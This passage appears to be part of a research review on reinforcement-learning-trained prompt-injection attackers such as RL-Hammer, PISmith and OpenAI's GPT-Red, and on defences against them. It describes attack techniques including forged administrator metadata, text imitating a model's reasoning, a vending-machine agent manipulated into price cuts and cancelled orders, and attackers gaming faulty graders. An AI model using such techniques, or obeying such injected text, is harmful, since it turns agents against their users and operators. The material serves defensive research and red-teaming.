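| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

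Someone testing a new defence therefore has to train a new attacker for it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), another defence paper, retrained RL-Hammer for each target, using five GPUs and 20 passes through the training data.

InjecAgent is easy for the attacker because the agent has only two tools. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o. That is close to the maximum, since GPT-4o carried out the same goals only 63% of the time when the user asked for them.

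### When no attack works at first

GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. If each of *K* attempts has a chance *s* of success, the probability of such a group is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*.

A group of eight attempts is useful for training when it contains both successes and failures. This happens in 57% of groups if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, but in fewer than 1% if the chance is 0.1%. RL-Hammer addresses this problem by attacking an easy model and a robust one together, with partial reward for breaking only one of them.

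In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that rare successes also speed up the collapse. The attacker copies the few texts that happened to work, its output becomes less varied, and it stops exploring before it finds anything better. They added a bonus for less predictable wording that applies only when the attacker's output becomes too uniform. They also multiplied the credit for rare successes, by a factor of up to five, for instance. The table shows average success rates for single attempts against an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, across 13 sets of text tasks.

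| Training method | ASR, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Extra credit for rare successes only | 9% |
| Exploration bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

Both remedies weaken as the attacker's success rate rises. They probably do more to help it find a first technique than a second.

Even PISmith never succeeded when trained directly against two versions of GPT-5.6. In *Climbing the Hill*, the same group at Pennsylvania State University trained one attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. The percentages below are shares of AgentDyn scenarios broken within ten attempts.

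| Models attacked in training | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| The target alone | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5 nano, then the target | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

Moving from weak to strong models works only if the attacker already succeeds occasionally against the next model, which the team could check with little effort before each stage. An attacker that had learned to beat GPT-4o mini almost never succeeded against Luna, so it could learn little from the second stage.

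Unlike RL-Hammer's attackers, the final attacker also worked well on models it had never trained against. On six such models, it broke between 21.8% and 95.4% of scenarios within ten attempts, including 87.1% on Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence. SecOPD's own agent tests used only a fixed attack, and this new result considerably weakens the idea that a better training signal can make up for simple training attacks.

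An attacker that transfers this well can still rely on a narrow range of attacks. In the AutoPI comparison, nearly all of this attacker's successful attacks contained a claim of authority.

### Rewards for variety

The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an early version of this approach that covered indirect injections. Its attacker writes a series of attacks and is rewarded for making each one different from those before it. By the end of the series, the attacks were nearly as varied as those from a model that had only been prompted.

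Wen and colleagues tried several such rewards with RL-Hammer and measured how similar its attacks were to one another. Lower scores mean more variety.

| Extra reward for variety in | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| The judge's opinion | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 |

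Each reward improved the measure it targeted, and attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time against an undefended Llama model. But Wen and colleagues read the attacks and found much the same strategy throughout. The attacker rewarded for low word overlap changed its capitalization and phrasing. The one rewarded for distant embeddings put an irrelevant trivia question in front of the same request.

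In the third row, the judge also rated the attacks as almost entirely different, although the attacker had not trained against that judge. Evidently, a language model asked to recognise new strategies can mistake a new opening for a new strategy.

### How OpenAI built GPT-Red

*GPT-Red*, published by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI in July 2026, describes an attacker that received far more training. The team started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

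OpenAI already had large collections of ordinary tasks for training agents. To turn a task into an attack environment, the software interrupts the agent when it calls a tool and lets the attacker edit a marked part of the result. The attacker might edit a web page, an email, a calendar description or a code file. In some environments it must submit an image, such as a web banner or a scanned receipt. The legitimate work comes from the original task, so new kinds of ordinary task can also become attack environments.

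GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, so it can't, for example, edit a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of the entry it is changing. It can also query the target a limited number of times, and it often learns how likely the target was to produce each token. The limits on what it can change are realistic for an outside attacker, but it has more information than such an attacker would have.

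Programs and language models check whether each attack is valid. They may enforce a maximum length or require the text to match the tool's format. An image that replaces a document must keep the facts the user needs.

Attackers also exploit faulty graders. In one simpler environment, the system's instructions banned emojis and symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such edge cases, and that doing so reveals little about the target's security.

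### The self-play loop

In self-play, the attacker and the defenders learn at the same time. One round of the calendar example would go like this:

1. The software chooses a task, its starting data and one defender from a varied group. Here the task is to summarise the week.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what it should achieve. Here those are Wednesday's description and the "Balloon" event.
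3. GPT-Red drafts a text, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. The software discards the trial runs.
4. The checks described above reject an invalid attack, which gets a reward of 0.
5. The software inserts the final text, and the defender continues from that point.
6. Graders score GPT-Red on whether "Balloon" appears, and the defender on resisting the attack and finishing the summary.
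7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Testing draft attacks on the defender makes a large difference. With a fixed attacker and the same number of queries, using each result to revise one attack worked better than making independent attempts.

Wallace and colleagues studied the loop in smaller experiments with direct injections. The attacker's success rate rose, dipped when the defender learned to resist, and rose again when the attacker found a new attack. The attacker made plain attempts to override the system's instructions early on and later used more elaborate attacks, including text that imitates the defender's reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's conclusion for its own.

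Defenders trained through self-play became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could revise its drafts. This is the paper's clearest evidence for self-play, because the competing methods ran in the same setting.

Self-play alone did not prevent mode collapse. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training only the attacker also made collapse more likely, and attackers trained this way did worse against other models. OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths so that no single trick would beat all of them.

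To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and replayed the attacks that succeeded against one defender on the others. Many didn't transfer, which they take as a sign of diverse strategies. This does show that the attacker adapted to each defender, but an attacker could get the same result by rewording one forged notice for each model. Labelling the attacks by technique would distinguish diverse strategies from rewordings of the same one.

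### GPT-Red against people and unfamiliar systems

To compare models with human red-teamers, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the first IPI Arena competition and had models replace the human attacks with new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than the people had. Some of its lead therefore comes from testing drafts, which an untrained attacker can also do. The scenarios also set the attacker's goal and where the attack text goes, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of situations GPT-Red would not.

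GPT-Red also did well in a different setup, stealing data from a coding agent in ten new tasks. GPT-5.5 kept up with it on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red continued to find attacks after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

The most realistic test was on an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a product worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack on the real system used forged metadata to make the message look like it came from a trusted administrator.

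### What it did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI put GPT-Red's attacks into the training of GPT-5.6 and reports these results:

| Test | Share of attacks GPT-5.6 resisted |
|---|---|
| Stronger GPT-Red attacks, new datasets and coding tasks, all held out | Over 50%, and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in IPI Arena scenarios | Over 96% of attempts |
| Human attacks from the competition, replayed | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
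| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |

In one test in the first row, OpenAI trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. This split is demanding, but both halves came from the same attacker, so they may share techniques. The last row compares models that differ in much more than GPT-Red training, and the test attacks came from a related attacker. OpenAI had also used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, so the table does not isolate how much the final version added.

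Outside results are less favourable. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in 69.6% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Luna on AgentDyn and 18.3% against GPT-5.6 Terra. Having trained on one of AgentDyn's three suites helped it. On AgentDojo, where it had not trained, it succeeded in 10.4% of attempts against Terra.

These figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because the tasks, reasoning settings and possibly the model versions differ. But a success rate below 4% against GPT-Red is not an upper bound for other trained attackers, and the one here started from a model with only four billion parameters.

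### Google's reward for new techniques

Google DeepMind, which published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026, used the reward to address mode collapse. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the company rewards its automated red-teamer for fundamentally different ways of manipulating a model, not for new wordings. In the calendar example, a reworded forged notice would not count as new, but a story that led to the same event might.

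This is a better target than word overlap, but it still requires a way to decide when two attacks use the same technique, and RL-Hammer fooled a language model on a similar question. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind has published neither a list of strategies nor coverage figures, so outsiders can't tell whether its red-teamer finds new techniques or has learned to make old ones look new. ReTA's dictionary serves a similar purpose, and He and colleagues at least explain how the dictionary works.

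### The case for doing without a catalogue

Developers train against published attacks until those attacks stop working. Self-play has an advantage over any fixed list because the attacker must find new attacks whenever the defender learns to resist the current ones. The attacker also tailors each text to the tool result it is given, which a tester using a catalogue must do separately.

The attacker also does not seem to need a list to discover techniques. GPT-Red discovered imitated reasoning independently, although other researchers found it at about the same time. On this view, a laboratory should spend its money on more environments and more defenders, and rely on training to find the techniques.

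For a company with OpenAI's resources, this argument is fairly convincing about the supply of attacks, but weaker about the discovery of new ones. Imitated reasoning would probably fall under structural spoofing in PIAtlas, since the text is disguised as something the model treats as trusted. GPT-Red also began as GPT-5.5, which was presumably trained on much of the published work on prompt injection, so it may have started with an implicit catalogue, as GPT-5 apparently did when it designed attackers for AgenticRed.

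The laboratories also still sort attacks by type. Google says it discovers and catalogues new attack vectors as part of its work on Gemini in Workspace. OpenAI named several of its internal test sets after types of attack, such as fake reasoning and system overrides.

### What a shared catalogue can still do

A catalogue can help an attacker start its search, as the sorted examples in *AgentSafeEvo* did. But *Climbing the Hill* shows that a series of easier targets can also get training started. Nobody has yet shown that running through a catalogue's attacks could supply the first successes against a frontier model. AutoPI's few successes against Claude Haiku 5.5 would give an attacker little to learn from.

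The evidence is better for detecting collapse. Damianakis and Psounis found the heavy reliance on authority claims by labelling a finished attacker's successes, and a trainer could do the same at regular intervals during training. No published project has used a shared taxonomy to detect collapse this way. The labels are a safer check if they are kept out of the reward, because an attacker rewarded for them could learn to add a useless sentence that earns a second label, much as RL-Hammer added trivia questions.

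Auditing coverage has worked on public attackers, since the AutoPI comparison showed which techniques each one missed. But an audit can overlook weaknesses within a technique. GPT-Red had learned to pose as a trusted administrator, so a checklist might have marked claims of authority as covered, but GPT-5.6 was still vulnerable to an attacker that seems to rely almost entirely on such claims.

Comparing laboratories by their coverage of a shared taxonomy is still a proposal. The Pennsylvania State University team notes that OpenAI has released neither GPT-Red nor the details of its training recipe. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind could label their successful attacks privately and publish only the number for each technique, which would reveal little to an attacker. Both would need to attack the same model with the same number of attempts, because few attacks of any kind succeed against a robust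 model.
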